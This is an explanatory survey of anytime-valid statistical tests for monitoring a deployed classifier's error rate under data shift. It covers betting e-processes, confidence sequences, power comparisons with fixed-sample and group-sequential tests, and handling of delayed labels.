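When the data change, "the risk is at most 10%" can mean either that the risk is at most 10% at every moment or that the average risk since deployment is at most 10%.

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that the expected loss at every step, given everything known before that step, is at most ε. The alternative is that it exceeds ε at one or more steps. Their test requires bounded losses and a label after each decision, but it allows any kind of change in the data and any dependence between cases. The betting product fits this null hypothesis exactly, because, like the likelihood ratio, it lets the risk vary freely below ε.

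Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence of a violation at some step up to the alarm, not necessarily at the latest one. For example, a faulty camera could raise the evidence to 19 over two bad weeks, and one ordinary mistake after its repair could then set off the alarm.

The authors also show that the alarm eventually sounds with probability 1 if the risk exceeds ε at all but finitely many steps. Their argument relies on bets that stay above zero and an excess risk that does not fade away. For the detection time, they consider a single change after T labels, from an acceptable risk to ε + μ, with a small fixed bet. The delay is then at most about

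(ln(1/α) + λεT) / (λμ).

The first term is the evidence needed for an alarm, and the second is the evidence the test may have lost while the model was good. With λ = 0.556, a change after 1,000 labels and a new error rate of 25%, the formula gives a delay of about 700 labels if the model made no mistakes before the change. If its earlier error rate was exactly 10%, the second term is zero and the delay is 36 labels.

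These figures are too optimistic, because the derivation replaces ln(1 + x) with x and so ignores the cost of random variation. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the log-evidence in the running example falls by about 0.011 per label, which leaves the evidence near 0.00002 after 1,000 labels. Using the actual average growth, the delays are about 1,030 and 240 labels. (Label counts worked out from average growth are approximations, because they ignore overshoot past the threshold.)

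Timans and colleagues gave each model an adjustable cut-off, such as the score above which it flags an image as an outlier, and ran a separate test for each candidate cut-off. They set both ε and α to 10%. In one experiment, the share of outliers among the images rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The others used satellite images taken in later years than the training data, and data from a ship's gas turbine as it gradually wore out. The table gives the average delay in steps over 50 runs, with one label per step.

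| Data | Betting test | Empirical-Bernstein test | Raw average | Cut-offs where the raw average gave too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier images | 349 | 833 | 77 | 71% |
| Satellite images | 239 | 329 | 137 | 3% |
| Ship turbine | 394 | 1,077 | 146 | 9% |

The raw average raises the alarm as soon as the observed average loss exceeds ε, with no allowance for chance. It was much faster, but at many cut-offs it gave false alarms in more than 10% of runs. The empirical-Bernstein test, which subtracts a penalty for the observed variance, was slower than the betting test on all three datasets. These two tests gave no false alarms at any cut-off, although the guarantee allowed them in up to 10% of runs, so both were conservative in these settings.

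Larger batches shortened the delay in steps but not in labels, so they do not help a team with scarce labels. On the outlier images, going from one label per step to ten cut the betting test's delay from 349 steps to 176 but increased the labels needed from 349 to 1,760.

The false-alarm guarantee also applies to each cut-off separately. If the team keeps switching to whichever cut-off still looks acceptable, the chance of at least one mistake can exceed 10%.

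All three rows use a sliding window of recent losses (the last 50 for the outlier images and the turbine, and the last 365 for the satellite images). The guarantee still holds if the window is used only to choose the bet, because the bet remains predictable. Multiplying only the factors inside the window would not be safe in general, because removing an old factor that is below 1 raises the evidence without a winning bet.

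The team can also reverse the bet, using the factor 1 + λ(ε − z), to collect evidence that the risk is low. Xu and colleagues use this form to certify settings of a model as safe. With a limit of 10% and the largest allowed bet, 29 correct predictions in a row raise the evidence above 20, but a single mistake reduces it to zero. Their certificate assumes that cases keep coming from the same distribution, so if the distribution can change, last month's correct predictions do not limit next month's risk.

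### Is the average risk acceptable?

The running risk is the model's expected loss averaged over the time since deployment. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) tests whether the running risk ever exceeds the model's original risk by more than a chosen tolerance. Later papers keep this approach. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) applies it to models that adapt to new data while in use, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adds predicted labels, which a later section covers.

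Suppose the original error rate is 10% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, so the limit is 15%. The model runs for 1,000 steps at 10%, then jumps to 25%. The every-step hypothesis, with the same 15% limit, is false from the very next step. After k more steps, the running risk is

(100 + 0.25k) / (1,000 + k),

which exceeds 15% only when k is greater than 500. For the first 500 steps after the jump, an alarm about the running risk would be a false alarm, even though the model is making two and a half times as many mistakes as before.

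Testing the every-step hypothesis does not guarantee a quick alarm either. If the team sets its bets with the approximate formula above and uses the whole history, the bet stays at zero until the average past loss exceeds 15%, which also takes 500 steps on average. With a window of 200 labels, betting resumes after about 67 labels. A later section covers restarting the test, which is another way to deal with a long history of low losses.

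The running risk can also stay acceptable while the every-step hypothesis is repeatedly false. Suppose a model has an error rate of 8% from Monday to Saturday and 20% on Sundays, with equally many labels each day. Its weekly average is 9.7%, so a team with a 10% limit may be content if it cares only about total errors. But a bettor who has noticed the pattern can bet only on Sundays, at λ = 1.11, and reach a wealth of 20 after about 70 Sunday labels. The resulting alarm correctly rejects the every-step hypothesis but would be false as an alarm about the running risk.

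As the Sunday bettor example shows, the betting product is not a valid test of the running risk, because varying the bets gives some labels more weight than others, while the running risk weights them all equally. When the risk drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use a calculation based on confidence sequences instead.

### Confidence sequences

The team can test every risk value m between 0 and 1 in parallel instead of testing a single limit. Each test starts with evidence of 1 and rejects its value if the evidence reaches 1/α. The set of values not yet rejected, updated after each label, is called a confidence sequence. It excludes the true risk only if the test of that value rejects it, which has probability at most α. With α = 5%, the set therefore contains the true risk at all times with probability at least 95%. Running infinitely many tests requires no further correction because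 only the test of the true risk can cause the set to exclude it.

For example, suppose the classifier made 30 mistakes on 200 labeled cases, and the team tests each possible error rate with the unrestricted average over design errors from the previous section, using a uniform prior. The error rates not rejected at that point run from 7.8% to 24.8%. A conventional 95% interval, valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, runs from about 10% to 20%.

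If the team only wants to detect a rise in risk, it needs just a lower bound on the risk and can raise the alarm when that bound exceeds the limit.

This construction assumes that there is one true risk to find. If the error rate moves from 10% to 25%, no single value of m describes the whole record, and the tests may eventually reject every value. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use betting bounds only when the risk is constant. For a drifting risk, they use an empirical-Bernstein bound, which rests on the expression

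exp(λ × D − (−ln(1 − λ) − λ) × V).

D is the sum of the differences between each loss and its expected value, and V is the sum of the squared differences between each loss and a forecast of that loss based on earlier losses. The expression is a test supermartingale for any fixed λ between 0 and 1. Because λ is the same for every label, the expression depends on the expected losses only through their sum, which is the running risk times the number of labels. The test averages the expression over many values of λ, and the lower bound is the smallest running risk for which this average stays below 1/α.

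GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for monitoring software, describes a version that averages uniformly over λ and compares the bound with a fixed limit. For the jump from 10% to 25%, with one label per step, a 15% limit and α = 5%, this version would typically raise the alarm about 1,100 steps after the jump. The running risk, averaged since deployment, takes 500 steps to reach the limit, and the test needs about 600 more to show that the excess is not due to chance. The page warns of this delay and suggests averaging over recent batches only, so that the test monitors recent risk instead of risk since deployment.

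### When the original risk is an estimate

Unlike a fixed limit such as 10%, a limit of "5 percentage points above the original risk" depends on a quantity that the team has only estimated from a finite set of labelled cases held back before release.

Podkopaev and Ramdas account for this by splitting the permitted false-alarm probability into two parts, δS for the original (source) data and δT for the data after deployment (the target). From the held-back cases, they compute an upper bound U on the original risk that is too low with probability at most δS. From the deployment data, they compute a lower bound L on the running risk that is ever too high with probability at most δT. The alarm sounds when

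L > U + tolerance.

If the running risk is acceptable, an alarm can occur only if L is too high at some time or U is too low. The false-alarm probability is therefore at most δS + δT. The two parts are typically equal, so a total of 5% allows 2.5% for each, and the evidence on the deployment side must reach 40 instead of 20.

The uncertainty in the original risk usually delays the alarm more than the higher threshold does. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 held-back cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate. With the same margin in the example above, an estimated original error rate of 10% would put the alarm limit at 17.5%. After the jump to 25%, the running risk would then take 1,000 steps to reach the limit instead of 500, before any allowance for chance in the deployment data. The plain Hoeffding bound, which ignores the low variance of the losses, would give a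 margin of 4.3 points and a wait of about 1,600 steps. Collecting more held-back cases can narrow this margin, which doesn't depend on the number of labels collected after deployment.

A team can avoid the cost by choosing an absolute limit, if it can justify one without reference to past performance.

The method worked as intended in their experiments. In a simulation of label shift, where class frequencies change but the cases within each class look the same, the share of one class rose from 25% to 85% in steps of ten percentage points. The empirical-Bernstein version consistently detected the resulting rise in running risk. They also fed distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways or vertically consistently did enough harm to cause an alarm, although it is arguably the mildest distortion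 to a human eye. Retraining the network several times gave the same result.

They also compared their approach with conformal test martingales, which test for any departure from independent, identically distributed data. Under slow drift, the martingales behaved much the same whether or not the change harmed accuracy. They also largely missed a harmful shift that was present from the first case after deployment, because the shifted data were consistent with one another.

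## How the power of these tests is measured and compared

All the tests described so far limit false alarms to 5%, so a team choosing between them will want to know how well each one catches a model that has become worse. Let τ be the number of labels seen at the first alarm, infinite if the alarm never sounds. For a given true error rate above 10%, statisticians use four measures:

- The rejection probability by step t, P(τ ≤ t), is the chance that the alarm sounds within the first t labels. It is the closest to the ordinary meaning of power.
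- The expected time to rejection, E[τ], is the average number of labels until the alarm.
- The growth rate, also called e-power, is the expected logarithm of the e-value for one label.
- A test has power one if the alarm eventually sounds with probability 1.

Power one is weak by itself, because a test can have it and still take years to sound the alarm.

### From growth rate to number of labels

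The payouts multiply, so their logarithms add. In the running example, a mistake adds ln(1.5) = 0.405 to the logarithm of the evidence, and a correct prediction subtracts 0.057. If the true error rate is p, the average change per label is

g = p × ln(q/p0) + (1−p) × ln((1−q)/(1−p0)).

At a true error rate of 15%, g is 0.0122. By the law of large numbers, the log-evidence after n labels is close to n × g when n is large. The alarm needs a log-evidence of ln(1/α), which is ln 20, or about 3.0. Hence

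labels needed ≈ ln(1/α) / g ≈ 245.

At ten labels a day, that takes 25 days. A stricter α raises the number of labels needed only modestly, because α enters only through its logarithm. At α = 1%, the test needs 376 labels. Halving the growth rate doubles the number needed.

Wald derived a more exact version for independent labels with a constant error rate, in which g × E[τ] equals the average log-evidence at the alarm, or ln(1/α) plus the average overshoot. In the running example, overshoot adds about a dozen labels, which raises the mean to about 257. Polson and colleagues checked the approximation that ignores overshoot on a coin, with 50% heads as the null hypothesis and 65% as both the design rate and the true rate. At a threshold of 20, the approximation gives 65.6 flips, while 200,000 simulated runs averaged 68.2.

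The standard deviation in those runs was 53 flips, so single runs can differ greatly from the mean. In the running example, half of all alarms come within about 190 labels but roughly one in nine takes more than 500, so a team that promises detection "in 25 days" will often be wrong.

*Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (2026) presents a test of whether two streams of data have the same distribution. It proves that the test's rejection time divided by ln(1/α) tends to 1 divided by the growth rate as α shrinks to zero. No other valid process does better in that limit. At α = 5%, however, ln(1/α) is only about 3, so terms that vanish in the limit can still matter.

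### When the design error is wrong

The team rarely knows the true error rate when it chooses q. The table compares the test designed for 15% with the test that uses the best q, which is the true rate.

| True error rate | Expected factor per label, q = 15% | Growth per label, q = 15% | Labels needed, q = 15% | Labels needed, best q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.011 | −0.0016 | no estimate | 1,425 |
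| 13% | 1.017 | 0.0030 | 1,004 | 649 |
| 15% | 1.028 | 0.0122 | 245 | 245 |
| 20% | 1.056 | 0.0354 | 85 | 67 |
| 25% | 1.083 | 0.0585 | 51 | 32 |

If the decline is larger than planned, the test loses some speed but still detects it sooner than a 15% error rate. If the decline is smaller than planned, the loss can be total. Polson and colleagues give the general rule in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from another. For error rates p and r it is

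D(p, r) = p × ln(p/r) + (1−p) × ln((1−p)/(1−r)).

The growth rate is D(p, p0) − D(p, q). It is positive only if the true error rate p is closer, as measured by D, to the design error q than to the tolerated rate p0. In the running example, the growth rate is zero at a true error rate of about 12.4%.

At a 12% error rate, the null hypothesis is false and the expected factor is above 1, yet the evidence tends to zero. After 1,000 labels the expected evidence is about 63,000, but a typical run has about 0.19, because a few runs with very many mistakes produce enormous evidence and raise the mean. A team has only one run, and the expected logarithm of the factor indicates how that run will probably turn out.

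*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* defines an e-statistic as having "non-trivial power" if its expected value exceeds 1 when the null hypothesis is false, and proves that a statistic described in a later section has it. By that definition, the 15% ticket has non-trivial power against a 12% error rate, even though a team that stakes everything on each ticket will usually end up with almost nothing.

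A mean above 1 is still useful because it guarantees that the team's wealth will grow if it stakes a small enough share on each ticket. Suppose the team stakes 40% of its wealth each time and keeps the rest. A mistake then multiplies its wealth by 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2, and a correct prediction multiplies it by about 0.978. These are the payouts for a design error of 12%, and the growth rate becomes 0.0021. Knowing how much to stake is difficult, and the adaptive bets of the previous sections address this problem.

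Negative growth also does not rule out an alarm. The evidence may reach 20 by chance before it declines, which happens in about 63% of runs at a 12% error rate. The other 37% never raise an alarm, so the test does not have power one against this error rate.

### Comparison with a fixed-sample test

A conventional test looks at the data once. To give it an 80% chance of detecting a 15% error rate, the usual normal approximation requires

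n = ((1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / 0.05)² ≈ 252 labels.

The closeness of the fixed-sample test's 252 labels to the e-process's 245 is a coincidence. The fixed-sample test always uses 252 labels and misses the decline one time in five. The 245 is an average over runs that all end in an alarm, some after 60 labels and some after 600. For 95% power, the fixed-sample test needs about 467 labels, while the e-process's mean stopping time does not change.

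The tests can be compared on equal terms by their probability of rejecting by label 252. The exact fixed-sample test rejects at 34 or more mistakes. Its power is about 77%, slightly below the planned 80%, because mistakes come in whole numbers. The e-process needs 38 mistakes to reject at label 252. Its probability of rejecting by then, including runs in which it crossed the threshold earlier, is about 63%, and it reaches 80% after about 375 labels.

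Koning and van Meer (2025) report a gap of similar size in *Anytime Validity is Free*. They tested whether a normal distribution has mean 0 when its true mean was 0.3, with at most 100 observations. The fixed-sample z-test rejected with probability 91%, and the sequential likelihood-ratio test, which used the true mean, rejected with probability 79%. When the sequential test instead used a running estimate of the mean, its power fell to 47%.

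They also show that checking early need not cause this gap. After each label, the team can compute the probability that the planned final test will reject, given the mistakes so far and assuming an error rate of 10% from then on. Divided by α, this probability is an e-process. It reaches 1/α as soon as the final rejection is certain, which happens at the 34th mistake in the running example, and it falls to zero once 34 mistakes are no longer possible. The team can therefore check after every label and keep all the power of the fixed-sample test, but it must choose the final sample size in advance. If the classifier has made only 33 mistakes by label 252, the e-process is zero and later labels cannot raise it.

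The advantage of sequential tests over fixed-sample tests grows as the permitted error probabilities shrink. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, gives the fixed sample size in the limit as ln(1/α) / D(θ*, p0), where θ* is a rate between the two hypothesized rates. If the permitted probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss shrink together, θ* is about 12.4% in the running example. The fixed-sample test then needs about four times as many labels as the e-process uses on average to detect the decline.

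### Group-sequential tests

Clinical trials have long used group-sequential tests, a compromise between testing once and testing continuously. Researchers analyze the data at a few planned times, with thresholds that keep the total false-alarm probability at α. Pocock's version applies the same threshold to the test statistic at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming version uses a threshold that is very strict early and close to the fixed-sample threshold at the end.

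*Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) compared both with a fixed design of 50 observations and 90% power. With four looks, both needed a larger maximum sample than the fixed design to reach the same power, but used fewer observations on average when the result was significant. For right-or-wrong outcomes, *Group sequential hypothesis tests with variable group sizes* (2022) computed optimal tests with at most three groups, whose sizes could depend on earlier results. These tests were more than 1.5 times as efficient as a fixed-sample test in every case examined, and up to 1.66 times as efficient as a one-look plan for small cancer trials.

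The O'Brien–Fleming idea also works with a look after every observation. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020), which compares survival times in clinical trials, gives the threshold for this case and points out that it requires a maximum sample size set in advance. For a maximum of 252 labels, the rule amounts to raising the alarm when the number of mistakes exceeds 10% of the labels by at least 9.33. The two tests then need these numbers of mistakes:

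| Labels seen | 63 | 126 | 189 | 252 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming | 16 | 22 | 29 | 35 |
| Likelihood-ratio e-process | 15 | 23 | 30 | 38 |

The e-process is slightly more lenient at first and stricter later, because it must reserve some of its permitted false-alarm probability for labels after the 252nd. The next table gives approximate results for a true error rate of 15% if all testing stops at label 252.

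| Test | Alarm by label 252 | Average labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample, one look | 77% | 252 |
| Fixed sample, alarm at the 34th mistake | 77% | 220 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, look after every label | 77% | 175 |
| Likelihood-ratio e-process | 63% | 180 |

On these figures, the O'Brien–Fleming test is the better choice for a team that will certainly stop at 252 labels. However, its threshold relies on a normal approximation, and its actual false-alarm rate in this example is slightly above 5%. It has also used its entire false-alarm allowance by label 252, whereas the e-process can continue with the same guarantee and will eventually detect a steady 15% error rate.

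E-values did better in a simulation in *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022). They rejected nearly as often as Pocock's test and tended to outperform the O'Brien–Fleming test, which is designed to reject rarely in small samples. The paper also cites an earlier study of survival data in which tests with a maximum sample size tended to have more power than open-ended ones.

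### Recovering what overshoot wastes

Part of the e-process's disadvantage comes from overshoot. If the evidence stands at 15, a mistake raises it to 22.5, which is 2.5 more than the threshold of 20 requires. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) caps the payout for a mistake so that the evidence lands exactly on 20, then raises the payout for a correct prediction until the bet is fair again. At an evidence of 15, a correct prediction then multiplies the evidence by 0.963 instead of 0.944. The improved test never stops later than the original and keeps the same guarantee.

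In their simulations with normal data, this saved between 3.4% and 11.8% of the observations when the design value was correct, and between 6.3% and 13.9% when the test estimated it from past data. The savings were largest for strong effects, where a single observation can push the evidence far past the threshold. Yes-or-no data overshoot the threshold by less, and the gain was small in an example based on election audits. In the running example, the method can save about a dozen labels at most, or roughly 5%. Where David Siegmund's approximations apply, they can be used to set a lower threshold directly. In a simple normal example, the test needed even fewer observations with these approximations, but it had no exact guarantee.

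### Why maximise the logarithm?

The growth rate became the standard measure of power through gambling theory. In 1956 John Kelly studied a gambler who repeatedly stakes part of his capital on favourable bets, and found that maximising the expected logarithm gives the fastest long-run growth. A standard example shows why the plain average misleads. Ramdas and Wang consider a ticket that pays 4 or 0 with equal probability. Staking everything doubles the expected wealth each time, but the first payout of 0 ruins the bettor. The log-optimal bettor stakes a third, so wealth either doubles or falls to two thirds, and it grows by a factor of 4/3 for each pair of one win and one loss. (The book gives 4/3 as the growth for every single ticket, which is too high.)

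Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that Kelly's strategy also reaches a distant target soonest on average. The open-ended likelihood-ratio test of one exact error rate against another shares the optimality of Wald's test at any threshold. Fischer and Ramdas recount that no test with an equal or lower actual false-alarm probability detects the alternative sooner on average. In the running example, overshoot lowers the actual probability to about 4.4%, so a test that uses the full 5% can be slightly faster.

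Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen made growth the design criterion for e-values in *Safe Testing* (2019). When the alternative contains many distributions, their GROW criterion maximises the worst-case growth rate. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) shows that without a gap between the null hypothesis and the alternative, the best worst-case growth is zero, which the constant 1 achieves. A team that applies GROW to the alternative "any error rate above 10%" therefore gets a test that can never raise an alarm. With the alternative "15% or more", it gets the likelihood ratio with q = 15%. A relative version of the criterion avoids this problem by comparing the growth under each alternative with the best growth possible under that alternative.

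### Tests with a deadline

Growth and power by a deadline are different goals. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) describes growth as the expected value of the log-evidence, and power at a fixed sample size as the probability that the log-evidence exceeds ln(1/α). A team that only wants an alarm at the 5% level gains nothing from evidence beyond 20, although the logarithm continues to increase. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) treats the logarithm as one of several possible utilities and notes that it assigns a rejection at the 1% level twice the utility of one at the 10% level.

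*Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen, 2026) illustrates the conflict with a coin-flip example. A bettor tests whether a coin is fair, believes it lands heads 80% of the time, and has evidence (wealth) of 12 with one flip left. Kelly's rule stakes 60% of the wealth, so even heads would raise it only to 19.2, below the 20 needed for an alarm. A stake of at least two thirds would reach 20 on heads, giving an 80% chance of an alarm.

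With more time left, the best stake depends on whether the bettor is on schedule. Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026), in *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, calculate the growth rate still required by dividing the log-evidence still needed by the number of observations left. If this rate is close to the Kelly growth rate, large departures from Kelly's bet are harmful. A bettor who is well behind can do better by betting more, since steady growth would reach the threshold too late. One who is ahead can do better by betting less to reduce the risk of a setback. All these strategies keep the false-alarm guarantee because the bettor still sets each stake before seeing the next observation.

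Baas and colleagues calculated the effect exactly for a cancer trial with at most 50 patients. The null hypothesis was a response rate of at most 10%, and the trial was designed to detect a rate of 24.2%, at which the fixed-sample test has about 80% power. The growth-optimal e-process had less power than a conventional design that stops once the final result is nearly certain. An e-process built to maximise power at patient 50 had more power than the conventional design by the end of the trial, but it rejected less often early on. Another, built to minimise the expected number of patients, rejected earlier.

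Few monitoring teams face a single hard deadline, but most would prefer an earlier alarm. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) lets the user assign a reward to each possible rejection time and then maximise the expected reward. If only rejections before a deadline count, and each hypothesis is a single distribution, the solution has the same power as the best fixed-sample test. If the reward decays exponentially, a constant bet is approximately optimal, and it approaches Kelly's bet as the decay becomes slower. Growth is therefore a reasonable goal for a monitor that will run for years, and Baas and colleagues likewise suggest that growth-optimal tests may suit trials with no planned end. For an audit with 252 paid labels, the test should be designed for that sample size.

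### What a fair comparison holds equal

The set-up of published comparisons often favours one test. In a fair comparison, every test has the same false-alarm limit and stays within it. The raw average exceeded its limit in the experiments of Timans and colleagues. The tests must also check for changes in the same direction. A test for both a rise and a fall in the error rate, with a 2.5% limit for each, has to reach 40 instead of 20, which takes about 300 labels in the running example instead of 245.

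A fair comparison also gives both tests the same number of labels, rather than the same number of time steps, and counts any labels used to estimate the original risk. How a test handles batches can also affect its power. Baas and colleagues found that placing one fixed bet on a whole block of outcomes substantially reduced power when the blocks were large. Betting on the outcomes one at a time, in their original order, kept the full power even though the analyst saw them only in blocks. A team that receives forty labels every Friday can likewise bet on them one at a time in their original order.

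Comparisons of power can easily overlook differences in how much information about the alternative each test uses. In Koning and van Meer's example, this information accounted for the difference between 79% and 47% power. A bet tuned on past declines in the same model's performance has a similar advantage over one chosen without past data. If one test is allowed to use such data, the other should be too.

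Tests being compared should have the same null hypothesis and assumptions. For example, detection times from a test of the running risk are not comparable with those from a test of the risk at every step. A z-test that assumes normal data with a known variance should detect a change sooner than a test that assumes only bounded losses, but its 5% false-alarm guarantee may fail if the data are not normal.

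## Labels that arrive late or selectively

The previous sections assumed that labels arrive promptly and in order. But a bank may learn of a missed fraud only when the cardholder complains. If the cases still awaiting labels are linked, multiplying their payouts can cause too many false alarms. The first labels to come back may also be unrepresentative of the rest.

### When the ordinary product still works

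Suppose every label arrives exactly 30 days after the prediction. If the cases are independent and each has at most a 10% chance of being a mistake, the team can multiply the payouts as the labels arrive, as before. One case's label carries no information about the next case, so it doesn't matter that the model handled the next case before the first label arrived. The delay can also vary between cases, provided it is unrelated to whether the prediction was right. The team can even choose its bet on a case after the prediction, using labels that have arrived since, as long as it has not seen that case's own label.

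The delay then only postpones detection. With ten labels a day, a 30-day delay raises the detection time in the running example from about 25 days to 55.

As with labels that arrive promptly, independence is not required if the chance of a mistake on the next label, given those already processed, is at most 10%.

### When overlapping bets fail

A weaker null hypothesis is that each prediction had at most a 10% chance of being wrong given what was known when the model made it. If labels arrive h steps late, the most recent labels known at that time belong to cases h steps old. The e-value for a case then has an expected value of at most 1 given what was known h steps before its label arrived, but perhaps not given the labels that arrived in between. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, call these sequential e-values at lag h. They developed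 the idea for forecasts made several steps ahead, where a new forecast is issued before the outcome of the previous one is known.

For example, suppose a model handles one case a day and each label arrives seven days later. Each week has an independent 10% chance of a corrupted data file that makes all of that week's predictions wrong. Otherwise, the model makes no mistakes. On any given day, none of the current week's labels has arrived, so the chance of a mistake is exactly 10% given what is known.

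Each ticket is therefore fair at the time of the prediction. But once Monday's label reveals a mistake, Tuesday's ticket is certain to pay 1.5. The expected product of a week's seven payouts is

0.1 × 1.5^7 + 0.9 × (17/18)^7 ≈ 2.3,

when it should be at most 1. One corrupted week multiplies the evidence by 17, and any two corrupted weeks among the first eight push it past 20. The probability of that is 19%, so the test exceeds its 5% limit within 56 labels.

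The team may well want an alarm about a model that fails for a whole week at a time. If so, it should test the stricter null hypothesis that the chance of a mistake is at most 10% given all earlier labels. The corrupted file violates that hypothesis, and the ordinary product is a valid test of it.

### Splitting the stream

For the weaker hypothesis, Arnold and colleagues split the cases into h interleaved subsequences. With a seven-day delay, one subsequence contains the Monday cases, another the Tuesday cases, and so on. By the time the model handles a Monday case, the previous Monday's label has arrived, so the payouts within a subsequence can be multiplied safely. If M1 to Mh are the h products, the combined evidence is their average:

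A = (M1 + M2 + … + Mh) / h.

Under the null hypothesis, A has an expected value of at most 1 at any time fixed in advance, but not at every stopping time, because the labels of one subsequence can carry information about tickets still open in another.

In the corrupted file example, suppose the team looks at the first Monday label. If the prediction was right, the team stops at once, with one payout of 17/18 and six products still at 1, an average of 0.992. If the prediction was wrong, the team waits for the other six labels, which are all mistakes, and ends with 1.5. Its expected evidence is 0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 1.5 ≈ 1.04, which exceeds 1 because the team stops before six more payouts of 17/18 can lower the average.

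The difficulty, as Henzi and Ziegel (2022) explain in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, is that a team that stops placing new bets can't withdraw those already made on the h − 1 cases still awaiting labels. They prove that the expected average is at most 1 if the team counts these pending labels after deciding to stop. In the example, the team would always have to wait for Sunday's label, which brings the expected evidence back to exactly 1.

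Ville's inequality relies on the expected evidence being at most 1 when it first crosses the threshold. The average may not meet this condition, so an alarm at 20 isn't guaranteed to have a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) studies the general problem, in which an e-process built on limited information loses its guarantee when someone with more information decides when to stop.

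### The corrected threshold

Arnold and colleagues repair the test by recording the highest value that each product has reached so far. The alarm sounds when

(max M1 + max M2 + … + max Mh) / h ≥ e × ln(h) / α,

where e is the constant 2.718. By Ville's inequality, the reciprocal of each running maximum is a p-value that remains valid however often the team checks. The factor e × ln(h) comes from a result of Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang about the harmonic mean of p-values. Multiplied by this factor, the harmonic mean is itself a valid p-value, however the original p-values depend on one another.

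At α = 5%, the thresholds are:

| Delay in steps (h) | 3 | 7 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | 60 | 106 | 185 | 245 |

*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* uses a different correction, an adjuster, that shrinks each running maximum before averaging. One simple adjuster replaces each maximum with half its square root. If all the products have the same maximum, that maximum must reach 1,600 before the adjusted average reaches 20. This is much higher than 106, which is a disadvantage for a team that only wants an alarm. But the adjusted average is a true e-process, so the team can stop at any time and report its value as evidence.

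### A worst-case rule for pending labels

Under Henzi and Ziegel's own stopping rule, the team keeps the plain average but raises the alarm only if that average would still be at least 20 after the worst possible outcomes for the pending labels. Each subsequence has at most one pending label, so those outcomes would leave the average no lower than its current value times the smallest factor that any pending label could contribute.

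Arnold and colleagues warn that the worst-case rule can be very conservative, which is true when a payout can be close to zero. In the running example, however, the smallest payout is 17/18, so one pending label raises the threshold only from 20 to 21.2. With a seven-day delay, the threshold stays below 106 for any design error up to about 83%. The worst-case rule is therefore generally the better choice for teams that test for moderate declines. It is less suitable for bolder bets. If a correct prediction would halve the evidence, one pending label raises the threshold to 40, and if it would reduce the evidence to zero, the alarm cannot sound while that label is pending.

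Splitting the stream usually increases the number of cases needed for detection more than raising the threshold does. The next table gives the approximate number needed to detect a 15% error rate with h = 7, assuming that the seven products grow at the same rate.

| Method | Threshold | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product, where valid | 20 | 245 |
| One subsequence, chosen in advance | 20 | 1,710 |
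| Average with the worst-case rule | 21.2 | 1,750 |
| Average of running maxima | 106 | 2,670 |

Averaging the products gains nothing over using the Monday cases alone if the products all grow together. If they vary independently, the products that happen to grow largest dominate the average, so the last two methods need fewer cases than shown.

Splitting the labels into subsequences can also make adaptive bets worse. Arnold and colleagues estimate the alternative separately within each subsequence, so each estimate uses only one in every h labels. The test remains valid if the team instead sets each bet using every label it had when the model made the prediction.

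### Late outcomes in weather and inflation forecasts

Henzi and Ziegel measured the effect of delay on rain forecasts for four European airports, made one to five days ahead. In one comparison, they tested whether a statistical model improved when it used the spread of a set of weather simulations. At Frankfurt, the e-value for an improvement was about 2,400 for one-day forecasts, 27 for three-day forecasts and 3.2 for five-day forecasts. A conventional fixed-sample test gave p-values below 0.01 at all five horizons. Henzi and Ziegel attribute the drop in e-values to the weaker method of combining them at longer delays. In their simulations, too, delay reduced the power of the e-values more than that of the conventional test.

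Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied the method of Arnold and colleagues to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They tested the null hypothesis that the probabilities stated 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead were calibrated. The ordinary product is valid for the one-month forecasts. For the 3-, 6- and 12-month forecasts, they used the average of running maxima, which must reach about 299, 487 and 675 respectively to reject the null hypothesis at the 1% level. They compared the results with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a conventional test of a distribution's shape, computed once on the whole record.

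The most overconfident forecasts came from Bayesian vector autoregressions, which model many economic series jointly. For the United States, the evidence against them rose sharply in the 2008–2009 financial crisis, to between 10^15 and 10^36 depending on the version and horizon. For the euro area, one version's three-month forecasts crossed the threshold by mid-2021, as inflation began to surge. The whole-record test did not reject these models' one-month forecasts in either region. Simpler models, such as one that forecasts no change in inflation, were better calibrated overall, but their one-month US forecasts failed in the 1990s.

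A single test at the end can miss a temporary failure. For one euro-area model, the evidence against its one-month forecasts stayed near 1 until late 2022 and then climbed to about 10^7, but a single test on the whole record gave a p-value of 0.815.

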